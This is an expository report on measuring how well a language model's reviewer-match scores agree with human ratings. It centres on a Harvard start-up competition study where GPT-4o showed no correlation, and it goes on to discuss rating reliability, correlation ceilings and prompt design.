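# Testing a language model's match-quality scores against human ratings with Kendall's tau-b and zero-, one- and few-shot prompts

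## What is being tested, and a study that found no correlation

A match-quality score measures how well a person's expertise fits something they may have to assess, usually on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Conference organisers use these scores to assign papers to reviewers, and a start-up competition can use them to assign companies to judges. Recruiters face a similar problem when they fit candidates to posts. In this report, a match is a pairing of one person with one object to assess, such as a competition judge with a start-up, whether or not anyone goes on to make the assignment.

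The scores matter because conferences use them to assign reviewers. *Who Is a Better Matchmaker?* (Xi, Pi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that computer science conferences have followed for many years. Software first scores every possible match between a reviewer and a submission. An assignment algorithm then chooses among the matches, within limits on how many submissions each reviewer can take. The Toronto Paper Matching System, which major machine learning conferences have adopted, looks for the assignment with the highest total score. PeerReview4All, a later algorithm, tries to improve the match for the worst-served submission. The assignment stage uses only the scores, not the papers or reviewer profiles, so any error in the scores carries over into the assignment.

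For academic reviewers, the best scoring methods draw on publications and citation links. Competition judges are often investors, founders or senior managers with no such record. What the organisers do have is a short biography, some areas of expertise and a list of industries. A large language model can read that text next to a start-up's pitch and rate the fit, without any training data and with very little programming, so it is an obvious thing to try. Research funders already use AI of various kinds to help select reviewers, as Sandström and Thelwall (2026) note in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*

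A model in this role is called an LLM judge. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the usual meaning of the term in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*: the model receives a rubric and a piece of text in its prompt and returns a rating on a fixed scale. Most LLM judges grade text written by another AI system, and rating matches is a less common use of the technique. The competition also has human judges, who are always called "competition judges" here to avoid confusion.

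An LLM judge returns a score for every match it receives, even if the score is meaningless, so its scores have to be compared with those of people who know the field. The usual summary of that comparison is a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. A judge that does well on one task may do poorly on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies, 13 of which reported a correlation between an LLM judge and experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, and the low ones came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts that the model had to rate on several dimensions at once.

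A second model also can't replace the human raters, because two models can make the same mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small models had a rank correlation of 0.48 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.30 with human ratings.

### Agreement in order and agreement in value

A model's scores can agree with human ratings in order without agreeing in value, and vice versa. Suppose competition staff rate three matches 2, 3 and 4. A model that gives them 3, 4 and 5 gets every number wrong but the order right. A model that gives each match a 3 gets one number right and is never more than a point off, but its scores don't help an organiser choose among the three.

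A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on order, regardless of the size of the scores. Kendall's tau-b is the most important one here. It compares matches in pairs, subtracts the number of pairs that the model and humans order differently from the number they order the same way, and adjusts for ties. Many of the studies below report Spearman's rho, which also measures agreement in order but is calculated differently.

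How far the two kinds of agreement can drift apart is plain from the work of Haldar and colleagues. They had Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, rate the fluency of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. Three experts had already rated every summary, and their median rating was 5 for 86% of them. Gemma 3 gave the experts' exact score on only 13%. A program that printed a 5 every time would have reached 86%. And yet the tau-b between Gemma 3 and the experts was 0.251, a modest positive correlation: the model was much too harsh, but it tended to be harsher where the experts were. The constant 5 puts nothing in order. (The two figures rest on slightly different inputs, since the exact-match count uses Gemma 3's scores after rounding to a whole number and the tau-b uses them before.)

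Models can also score too leniently, as a study of research funding shows. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 recent British grant applications on the funders' six-point scale. In one funding call with 524 applications, the human reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the best model, the largest version of Gemma 3, averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of only 0.29. Such scores are poor estimates of what a reviewer would give, but their rank correlation with the reviewers' average scores was generally positive, with a mean of 0.26 over four calls. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is the only useful measure of accuracy for this purpose, because anyone can convert the scores to the human scale afterwards by adding and multiplying. *Benchmarking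 LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for automated phone agents, where human and model scores often had the same order across quality measures but different levels.

For assigning people to submissions, the argument mostly holds. If a model rates every match one point too high, the assignment doesn't change, because each submission gets a fixed number of reviewers and so every possible assignment gains the same number of points. But a model that ranks matches correctly and narrows the gap between a 3 and a 5 can still give the wrong assignment the highest total. Order is therefore the first thing to check, and a model that gets it wrong is of little use, because no rescaling that preserves the order of its scores can fix the error.

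The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if the two sets of scores were independent, so a small p-value is evidence of some relationship. A "shot" is an already rated example included in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains none, a one-shot prompt contains one and a few-shot prompt contains several.

### The test at the Harvard President's Innovation Challenge

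The Harvard President's Innovation Challenge is a yearly competition that awards more than $500,000 to start-ups founded by Harvard students and alumni. In 2025 it had 101 semifinalist ventures and 231 competition judges. Each venture needed 12 judges, and each judge could take at most seven ventures, all in the judge's own track and free of conflicts of interest. Until then, a programme administrator had assigned the judges by hand, which took about a week each year. The number of possible matches rose from 22,512 in 2021 to 37,373 in 2024, and it was hard for one administrator to pass on what they had learned about good matches to the next.

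Xi and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Harvard, set out to automate the matching. They had four years of past assignments, between 1,400 and 2,100 matches a year, but did not use them as a standard because a past assignment doesn't show how good the match was. The administrator had also worked by informal rules of thumb, grouping ventures and competition judges into small clusters. So members of the research team and the competition's staff rated 105 matches without relying on the old groupings. A 1 meant that the competition judge had no relevant expertise, and a 5 meant that the judge's expertise matched the venture's area precisely. The researchers used these 105 ground-truth ratings to test GPT-4o and to fit their own system.

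The text that described each side of a match came from the competition's records. The historical data had 88 columns, 43 on ventures and 45 on competition judges, and they ranged from full paragraphs to fields with a single word or nothing in them. After going through them by hand, the researchers dropped internal identifiers, timestamps and columns that were mostly empty. They kept nine columns for ventures, among them the industry, the description, the pitch, the problem and the proposed solution. For competition judges they kept 35, including the short biography, areas of expertise and industry focus. Where a competition judge's profile had fewer than 50 words, they added public information from LinkedIn and company websites, which the organisers had collected and verified. (The organisers changed their forms in 2025, and the researchers mapped the new fields onto the old ones, which left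 eight columns for ventures and 15 for competition judges.)

The LLM judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o (version gpt-4o-2024-08-06). The researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes randomness from the model's choice of words. They prompted it to act as a manual assigner matching judges with ventures for a competition. The prompt introduced a block of text about the venture, then one about the judge. The researchers asked the model to rate the match from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), considering whether the judge had technical expertise in the venture's area. They also instructed it to internalise its reasoning and output only a number.

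The short prompt describes each end of the scale with one word and leaves 2, 3 and 4 undefined. It singles out technical expertise, although Xi and colleagues stress that judging a venture also takes a sense of markets and business models. It doesn't let the model write anything before giving a score.

The researchers ran the prompt with no rated examples, with one, and with two. They then calculated tau-b between GPT-4o's scores and the ground-truth ratings.

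| Setting | Rated examples in the prompt | Kendall's tau-b | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | -0.02 | 0.822 |
| One-shot | 1 | 0.00 | 0.980 |
| Few-shot | 2 | 0.02 | 0.752 |

All three are null results, meaning the correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero. With 105 matches, there are 5,460 comparisons. If all 105 were in the test, a tau-b of 0.02 or -0.02 means that the number of comparisons on which GPT-4o and the humans agreed differed by fewer than 140 from the number on which they disagreed. An organiser who used these scores to choose the better of two matches would have done about as well by tossing a coin. The change from -0.02 to 0.02 as examples were added is far too small to count as a trend. The p-values alone do not show how large a true correlation a test of this size could have missed.

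### Where GPT-4o stood in the larger system

The GPT-4o test appears in a short appendix to Xi and colleagues' paper on the Hybrid Lexical-Semantic Similarity Ensemble, a system that adds up the weighted scores of several simpler components. They started with 47 candidate components. Four used TF-IDF, which compares the words of two texts and gives rare words more weight. Eight used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Another 32 combined the two techniques, and the last three were GPT-4o with each of its three prompts.

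The researchers then looked for non-negative weights, summing to one, that made the combined score match the ground-truth ratings as closely as possible. They repeated the fit five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the data, and kept only the components whose weight exceeded 0.01 in every round. Five components met that threshold (one TF-IDF, three embedding and one hybrid), but none of the three GPT-4o scorers did.

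That exclusion is consistent with the null result but adds little evidence for it, because 31 of the 32 hybrids also failed, and a component can get no weight if another one already provides the same information. The tau-b values are more direct evidence about GPT-4o.

The finished ensemble performed about as well as staff on the smallest of the three tracks, which had 19 ventures and 66 competition judges. The staff and the software made their assignments independently. The competition judges then rated how well each venture matched their own background and expertise, again from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced the match. Fifty-nine replied, rating 309 matches. The software's matches averaged 3.90 and the manual ones 3.94, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). Both averages include the 82 matches that both methods had chosen. The manual assignment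 took 8 to 12 hours, while the automated one took one or two hours of data collection and a minute or two of computing.

An AI system matched human experts at assigning competition judges, but a language model like GPT-4o did not contribute to that result. The components that produced it compare words and embeddings, and none of them takes a prompt. A reader who sees only the headline could easily credit a language model with the success.

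After the competition, the team found a bug in its code. Tokenization, the step that cuts a text into the units a model processes, was misaligned in the hybrid components, one of which was in the final ensemble. After the team fixed the bug, the comparison between software and staff still showed no significant difference (p = 0.76), and 168 of the software's 194 rated matches stayed the same. The bug may have affected which components received a weight. It does not affect the correlations for GPT-4o, which was not a hybrid and produced its scores in a different way.

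### What the paper leaves unreported

The appendix is only a few lines long and omits several details that affect how to interpret the three zero correlations. Most basically, Xi and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o gave each score from 1 to 5. A model that scatters its scores at random over the whole scale and a model that gives nearly everything a 4 can both end up with a correlation near zero, but they need different remedies. The second behaviour is a real possibility, given the results in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026). Human reviewers in that study gave average scores of 3.4 to manuscripts that were clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clear acceptances, while two language models that read the same texts gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A count of GPT-4o's scores would show whether they were similarly bunched together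 in the Harvard study.

The paper also gives no tau-b values for the other 44 components or for the ensemble, so it is unclear whether a plain comparison of words would have reached 0.1 or 0.4 on the same 105 matches. For the ensemble, it reports agreement in value. On the data used to develop the ensemble, 85% of its scores fell within one point of the human rating and 37% matched it exactly. For GPT-4o, the paper reports only agreement in order. These figures cannot be compared, because scores can agree closely in value without agreeing in order. For the fluency ratings, a constant answer would have been right 86% of the time without ranking anything.

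The paper also omits the rated examples from the one-shot and few-shot prompts and prints only the rest of the prompt. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two few-shot examples showed a good match and a bad one or two of the same kind, or whether they came from the 105 matches used for the test.

The paper does not state how many people rated each match, how closely they agreed, or how the team picked those 105 matches from the thousands available. The raters' agreement with each other is the benchmark for judging a model's result. In the British grant study, the best model's correlation with individual reviewers averaged 0.19, while the reviewers' correlation with each other averaged only 0.24. Sandström and Thelwall, who scored 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994, found a best correlation of 0.33 between a model and the experts, a little over half the correlation among the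 reviewers. If the Harvard raters agreed closely, a tau-b of zero is a clear failure of the model or the prompt. If they hardly agreed, no scorer could have done much better, though the ensemble's fit to the same ratings makes this less likely.

Finally, the team had a second set of human ratings, 309 from the competition judges, but reports no test of GPT-4o against them. These are three times as many as the ground-truth ratings, and they come from the people who know their own expertise best. The staff and researchers rated from outside how well a profile matched a venture's area, whereas each competition judge rated how well a venture suited their whole background. A model's scores can show almost no correlation with one group's ratings and still follow another's fairly well. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600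 news summaries with two panels' ratings of the same summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers, depending on the quality being rated.

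## Where the human ratings come from and how far they can be trusted

The ground-truth ratings in the Harvard study came from staff and researchers who judged other people's expertise. Organisers can instead ask each person how well a submission fits them, or skip ratings and infer expertise from a record such as authorship. Each source has its own weakness, and a model's scores may agree with one source but not another.

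### Who can rate a match

The person being matched knows the most about their own expertise, including whatever their biography leaves out, but the value of their rating depends partly on when they give it. Many conferences let reviewers bid for papers in advance, and some researchers have used these bids as ratings. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) points out that reviewers bid after a very brief look at a paper, and that a bid reflects willingness to review the paper as well as expertise.

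Reviewers know a paper much better after reviewing it, but by then they can only rate the papers they received. If the software wrongly gave a match a low score, the reviewer never received the paper and couldn't rate the match, so the ratings can't reveal that error. The 309 ratings from Harvard's competition judges have this limitation. The question Xi and colleagues asked the judges also defined a 5 as both an excellent match and confidence in one's feedback.

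Self-ratings also depend on self-image, an effect that Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026) call self-efficacy bias in *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*. A cautious expert and a confident beginner might both choose a 3. The bias does little harm if a test only compares ratings by the same person, because that person's modesty affects all of them. But it matters a great deal when an organiser has to choose between two people for one submission, as organisers often do.

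Outside raters can hold all reviewers to the same standard, but they know less about each one. For an early dataset by Mimno and McCallum, established researchers rated 650 matches between papers and reviewers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that such raters may have incomplete information about a reviewer's expertise. Five annotators independently assessed 100 matches to check the LLM judge in *MERIT* (2026), a method for assigning reviewers, and their majority view became the reference. Using the majority view removes individual mistakes, but it can't make up for information that all five annotators lack.

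The raters' knowledge of the subject also matters. In *ReviewScore* (2025), a study of misinformed points in peer reviews, most disagreements came from annotators whose research was far from the paper's topic. Competition staff could have the same difficulty when they rate the match between a biotechnology investor and a biotechnology start-up.

Authorship data is the easiest to collect because it requires no ratings. OpenReview, a platform that many conferences use to run peer review, tests its scoring software by removing one paper from the collection and checking whether the software ranks that paper's author among the best reviewers for it. However, conferences need reviewers for papers by other people. Authors also tend to reuse their own vocabulary, which gives an advantage to software that matches words.

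Amado Olivo and colleagues used both authorship and self-reports to test match scores on 435 proposals for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. Each team had to nominate one investigator as a reviewer, which made a pool of 379 people. The authorship test measured how highly a scoring method ranked the nominated investigator among all 379. Keyword matching put that person in the top 25 for 70% of proposals, while GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, did so for 52%.

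The second test used 4,350 matches in which reviewers had described themselves as experts, intermediates or non-experts on the proposals they received. This time GPT-4o mini came out ahead, with 0.811 against 0.789 on a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. TF-IDF was the best method in both tests. The reversal may not be entirely due to the labels, because in the second test each method only had to order the ten reviewers already assigned to a proposal. Still, an organiser who had run only one of the tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

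### Two datasets of self-ratings

Stelmakh and colleagues avoided the problems with bids and with ratings given after review. They asked computer scientists to recall five to ten papers they had read in the past year but not written, and to rate their expertise in reviewing each one. The participants knew the papers reasonably well, and no assignment software had influenced which papers they rated. Fifty-eight researchers gave 477 ratings.

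The scale ran from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, giving 17 possible ratings. A 1 meant the person was not qualified to review the paper, a 3 meant they could write an adequate review although a substantial part lay outside their expertise, and a 5 meant they could evaluate every aspect. The small steps were meant to reduce ties, because equal ratings don't show which of two papers suits the person better.

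The researchers also asked participants for a mixture of papers, some on which their expertise differed widely and some on which it was nearly equal, and for examples that might fool software. They suggested a paper on how information spreads through social networks, which a program might wrongly match with a specialist in information theory. About two thirds of the ratings were above 3. The instructions make the data good for comparing methods, but a method's error rate on deliberately tricky papers may differ from its error rate at a conference. About 40% of the participants worked or studied at Carnegie Mellon University and 45% were PhD students, so they were not a typical reviewer pool either.

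*RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LR-Bench, a larger and more recent dataset built using a different method. The team collected 161,228 AI papers from October 2023 to October 2025 and sampled 800 from each of five fields, 4,000 in total. For each sampled paper, software searched for similar papers and listed their authors as possible reviewers, leaving out anyone who had written with the sampled paper's own authors. The team then emailed these candidates and asked them to rate their familiarity with up to six papers after reading only the titles and abstracts.

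By 19 December 2025 the team had 407 responses with 1,069 ratings. They deleted eight duplicates, keeping the most recent rating in each case. They then looked for suspicious patterns, such as a person giving nearly the same score to everything, which flagged 23 ratings, and removed six of those after inspecting them by hand. That left 1,055 ratings from 406 people. Every level of the scale had a description:

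| Rating | Description, in short | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Active in the subfield; has recently published closely related work or could write a similar paper | 176 | 16.7% |
| 4 | Very familiar with the field; could reproduce the method and judge technical details | 273 | 25.9% |
| 3 | Works in a related field and understands the core concepts | 305 | 28.9% |
| 2 | Has heard of the field and can follow the abstract | 201 | 19.1% |
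| 1 | Cannot understand the terminology or core logic | 100 | 9.5% |

Descriptions like these make it more likely that two people mean the same thing by a 3. They also affect what the scale measures. In LR-Bench, someone can reach a 5 because of their recent publications, while a 5 from Stelmakh and colleagues depends only on the ability to review. A program that reads publication lists might do better on LR-Bench's definition for that reason alone.

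Recipients learned from the email that an algorithm had identified them as potential experts, which may have encouraged high ratings. Even so, 28.5% of the answers were a 1 or a 2, so the ratings vary enough to be useful for a test. The low ratings also suggest how often text similarity picks the wrong person.

The five-point scale produces many ties. LR-Bench contains 1,625 pairs of papers rated by the same person, and in 440 of them (27%) the person gave both papers the same score. Comparisons between two people's ratings of the same paper are closer to the decision an organiser has to make, but they are much scarcer because 640 of the 825 papers have only one rater. After discarding ties, Liu and colleagues had 1,185 comparisons of two papers for one reviewer but only 214 of two reviewers for one paper.

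Neither dataset shows how much a rating would change if the rater repeated it. Raters reported on their own expertise, so each match has only one rating. The eight duplicates in LR-Bench came closest to repeat measurements, but some may have been corrections. Variation between ratings is easier to measure with outside raters, because several people can rate the same match.

### Reliability and the ceiling on correlation

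Reliability is the share of the variation in human ratings that would recur if comparable raters rated again. To make this precise, suppose that each rating is the sum of two parts. The first, T, is the average rating that a match would get from a very large number of comparable raters. The second, E, is an error that differs from one rater to the next. If the errors are unrelated to T and to each other, the reliability of a single rater is

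R₁ = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Two raters who score the same matches independently share only T. If their errors are equally large, the correlation between their ratings equals R₁, and this is how researchers usually estimate it.

Averaging raises reliability because errors partly cancel. With k raters per match, the variance of T stays the same and the variance of the error falls to Var(E)/k. Putting that into the definition gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

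Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.50 / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75.

Error in the ratings also limits how strongly any model's scores can correlate with them. A perfect scorer that always outputs T has a covariance of Var(T) with the averaged ratings, because the remaining error is unrelated to T. Dividing by both standard deviations gives a correlation of √Rₖ, the square root of the ratings' reliability. If an imperfect model doesn't share the raters' errors, its expected correlation is its correlation with T multiplied by √Rₖ, so √Rₖ is the ceiling. If the model and the raters both score long biographies too high, the correlation between their scores can exceed √Rₖ.

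| Raters per match | Reliability, if one rater has 0.24 | Ceiling | Reliability, if one rater has 0.50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The 0.24 is the correlation between reviewers in the British grant study, where the best model's 0.19 looked nearly as good as a human. But a perfect scorer would have reached about 0.49 with a single reviewer, roughly twice the correlation between two reviewers. The model had more room for improvement than the human figure suggests. (This is an approximation, because the formula applies to Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the grant study used rank correlation.)

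Kendall's tau-b has no equally simple ceiling, and it is usually lower than Pearson's correlation. For normally distributed scores without ties, a Pearson correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a tau of about 0.49. A tau-b of 0.45 could therefore be close to the best possible result even when the table gives a Pearson ceiling of 0.70.

Unreliable ratings pull a correlation towards zero, but they rarely explain a correlation of zero by themselves. A model that correlates at 0.60 with T would still correlate at about 0.29, on average, with a single rater whose reliability is only 0.24. The Harvard ratings would have to be close to pure noise for a good model to show no correlation with them.

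*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows how to estimate the ceiling from real data, where the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement vary between items. The method estimates the noise by dividing the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings for that item, then averaging the results. Subtracting this estimate from the variance of the item averages leaves the variance that a perfect scorer could explain. The ceiling is the square root of that variance's share of the total.

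To check the method, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into halves. The square of the ceiling estimated from one half should predict the correlation between the two halves' ratings. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80 for a set of speech clips and both 0.73 for film ratings. For another speech dataset, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual one was 0.30, which puts the ceiling for half of its raters at only about 0.5. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, so a set of 105 matches is large enough if at least three people rate every match.

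*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives the same ceiling for ratings of audio and video quality. It also notes that the rating scale itself can introduce error. If an item's true quality is 3.3, a single rater using whole numbers must be off by at least 0.3, while three raters can average 3.33.

Many studies report how well humans agree with each other alongside how well the model agrees with them. In *RECITE* (2026), a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials, agreement between human experts ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.69. Reporting both numbers is good practice, but a model whose score falls within the human range isn't necessarily as good as a human.

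*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains why a dataset full of disagreements makes a model look better than it is. When two people disagree about an item, even a random third answer agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. In one of the paper's datasets, five people decided whether one sentence followed from another. Across all items, agreement among the humans was 0.70, and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority was 0.72. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's agreement was only 0.83. Human agreement on those items was 1.00 only because they were selected for it. The 0.83 is more informative because it means the model made mistakes on items that no human found doubtful.

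They found a similar pattern with tau on 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated for relevance. Mistral Large 2 had a tau of 0.65 with the experts' median rating where all three agreed, and 0.40 where all three differed. Over the whole dataset, replacing the median with a single expert's ratings lowered its tau from 0.49 to 0.38. Where all three experts differed, Mistral had a higher tau than Claude 3 Sonnet against the median (0.40 to 0.35) but a lower one against one expert (0.17 to 0.20).

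### Reliable ratings of the wrong thing

All of this assumes that T, the value on which raters converge, is the quality the test is supposed to measure. Raters can agree closely and still be measuring something else. For example, Narayanan compared two panels' ratings of the same 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, followed the three experts' ratings fairly well but hardly followed the five crowdworkers' ratings at all.

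The crowdworkers do not appear to have been careless, because their ratings were reliable. The average of the five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the average of the three experts' ratings. A perfect scorer's correlation with the crowd average is limited to the square root of that average's reliability, or about 0.91. A researcher who had only the crowd ratings would have found nothing wrong with them and blamed the model for the disagreement.

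Narayanan ruled out several other explanations:

- The model was not too weak. From the smallest version to the largest, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. The experts' own average predicted the crowd no better than the model did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.
- The crowdworkers were not simply giving a general impression in place of the specific quality. Their overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' overall ratings.
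- Length was not the cause either, since crowd ratings had almost no correlation with the length of a summary.
- The gap remained when Narayanan used the model's most probable rating in place of an average weighted by probability.

Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles. The choice of system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The choice of article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, which doesn't help in choosing the best one.

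Match ratings can be checked in a similar way. If the ratings differ between competition judges but hardly vary across the start-ups each judge could take, the raters may be scoring the judge's seniority rather than the match. Such ratings could be perfectly reliable and still be useless for assigning judges to start-ups.

The study covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. It uses Pearson correlation, so its figures are not directly comparable with the tau-b values from Harvard. It also doesn't establish why the two panels differed, or that the experts were right. The crowdworkers rated once, whereas the experts rated a second time after seeing each other's scores. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of that gain may reflect corrected mistakes and some may reflect conformity,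 and a reliability estimate can't distinguish them.

Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings and found that only this one allowed an item-by-item comparison of two panels. Some of the others had only one panel of raters, and some had merged the ratings or removed the raters' identities. Two included only the three ratings per item that agreed most, out of as many as five, which makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

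### What a rating protocol should record

At least two people should independently rate some of the same matches so that reliability can be estimated, and three allow a better estimate. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed peer reviews of 82 papers, and a second scientist independently assessed 27 of them, which gave 908 items with two ratings. A second rater can also show how much a result depends on who does the rating. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), three annotators rated the same 30 peer reviews, and the correlation with a set of computed quality scores was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the annotator. Only one annotator rated each of the remaining 70 reviews, so the choice of annotator could have made a real difference for those reviews.

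With self-ratings, the closest equivalent is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. An outside rater is also useful but doesn't measure the same thing, because a disagreement might reflect something the person knows about themselves that the outsider doesn't.

The data should include each rater's separate ratings under an anonymous label, because individual ratings can't be recovered from an average. Raters should record their first scores before any discussion, and those scores should be kept too.

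The organisers should also record what each rater saw. The participants in the Stelmakh study had read the papers, while those in LR-Bench had seen a title and an abstract. Competition staff may have met a competition judge or remember them from an earlier year, but the model has only the text in its prompt. If the ratings draw on knowledge that the text doesn't contain, a low correlation may be due to the missing information rather than the model. To check this, the organisers can give a few people exactly the text that the model receives and ask them to rate the same matches. If their ratings also correlate poorly with the ground truth, the organisers should improve the profiles before looking for a better model.

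## How the model turns a prompt into a score

Suppose a competition judge spent ten years at a medical-device company and now invests in diagnostics, and a start-up sells scheduling software to hospitals. To score this match, a program puts the judge's profile, the start-up's description, a question and a rating scale into one prompt. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. When the prompt asks for a single digit from 1 to 5, nearly all the probability should fall on those five digits. A rule called the readout turns the probabilities into a single number, the score.

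The choice of model can affect the score more than any other choice in this chain. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tried ten recent models with several prompts and rating scales, and the model accounted for more of the variation in results than the prompt or the scale. The other choices are easier to change, and some also make a large difference.

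### The criterion and the scale

If the prompt defines only 5 as good and 1 as bad, the model has to infer what a 3 means. It could give the investor in the example a 2 for never having worked in software or a 4 for knowing how hospitals buy things. Defining a 3 as experience in a related field makes the choice of score much clearer.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) measured how much such descriptions help, using the same version of GPT-4o as the Harvard study. The model rated answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5. Some prompts included a reference answer, but match scoring has no equivalent, so the prompts without one are the better comparison. At temperature 0 and with no written reasoning, the correlation with human ratings was 0.612 when the prompt contained a criterion and level descriptions, and 0.378 when it contained neither. The drop is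 large, but 0.378 is still well above zero, so if match scoring behaves similarly, a bare prompt alone would not explain the Harvard result.

Not every level needs a description. Yamauchi and colleagues got about the same correlation when they described only levels 1 and 5 as when they described all five. But their descriptions were specific to each task and much fuller than "good" and "bad".

Detail in a prompt seems to help most where people don't share a standard. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked models to rate sentences for sentiment and for toxicity. Longer prompts made almost no difference for sentiment, where human raters agreed closely. For toxicity, where they agreed less, longer prompts raised the models' agreement with the human average from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect. The longer prompts also contained examples, so the descriptions may not account for the whole gain. Match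 quality is probably more like toxicity, since two organisers can easily disagree about how much a background in hospitals counts.

The order of the score descriptions can also affect the score, because some models favour an option for its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rearranging a list of five described levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A model without this bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters chose the last position 31% of the time and the first only 12%, while a smaller OpenAI model favoured the first. Averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the strongly biased models, and about two thirds of the improvement came from the first three orders.

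A wider scale lets a model express smaller differences. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* on a task close to match scoring, judging how well a résumé fits a job. For each of 14 jobs, they had an AI model write a résumé that met every requirement, then made versions with required qualifications removed or preferred ones added. Four models judged all 210 résumés. When three qualifications changed, scores from 0 to 100 responded most reliably, followed by scores from 1 to 5 and then pass-or-fail verdicts. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted every version.

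The same score on a wide scale can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 to 73 across models. An organiser who scores half the matches with one model and half with another therefore can't simply put the results in one list.

### One question or several

A prompt can ask for one overall score or ask separately about the competition judge's knowledge of the technology, the market and the business model. Separate prompts are meant to limit the halo effect, in which a rater who is impressed by one quality also rates the others too highly. Psychologists documented this effect in people long ago, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites related effects in LLM judges as a reason to judge each criterion separately. In the hospital example, the investor's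 medical background could also raise the score for software expertise. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the criteria also shifts the scores when one prompt contains several questions.

Separate answers also let an organiser see why a match scored poorly, provided the answers are right. Roy and colleagues asked four models to mark individual qualifications as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for removed ones ranged from 26% to 87%. A model that misses gaps will overrate weak matches in every area. The organiser also has to decide how to weight each area in the total, which an overall question leaves to the model.

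### Reasoning before the score

A language model produces one token at a time, calculating each from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. If the model writes, before giving a score, that the investor understands hospital purchasing but has no software experience, those words change the probabilities of the digits that follow. An explanation written after the score can't affect it, because the model has already produced the digit.

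The Harvard prompt asked for internal reasoning, but GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering, so the digit was the first thing it produced. GPT-4o computes each token with a fixed number of layers, and an instruction to reason internally doesn't add any. The model can still relate the two texts to each other within those layers, but it has no written intermediate steps to build on.

Models trained to reason generate their reasoning first, often hidden from the user, and then the answer. An instruction to output only a number shortens the answer but can leave the reasoning in place. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that some models keep reasoning even when told not to.

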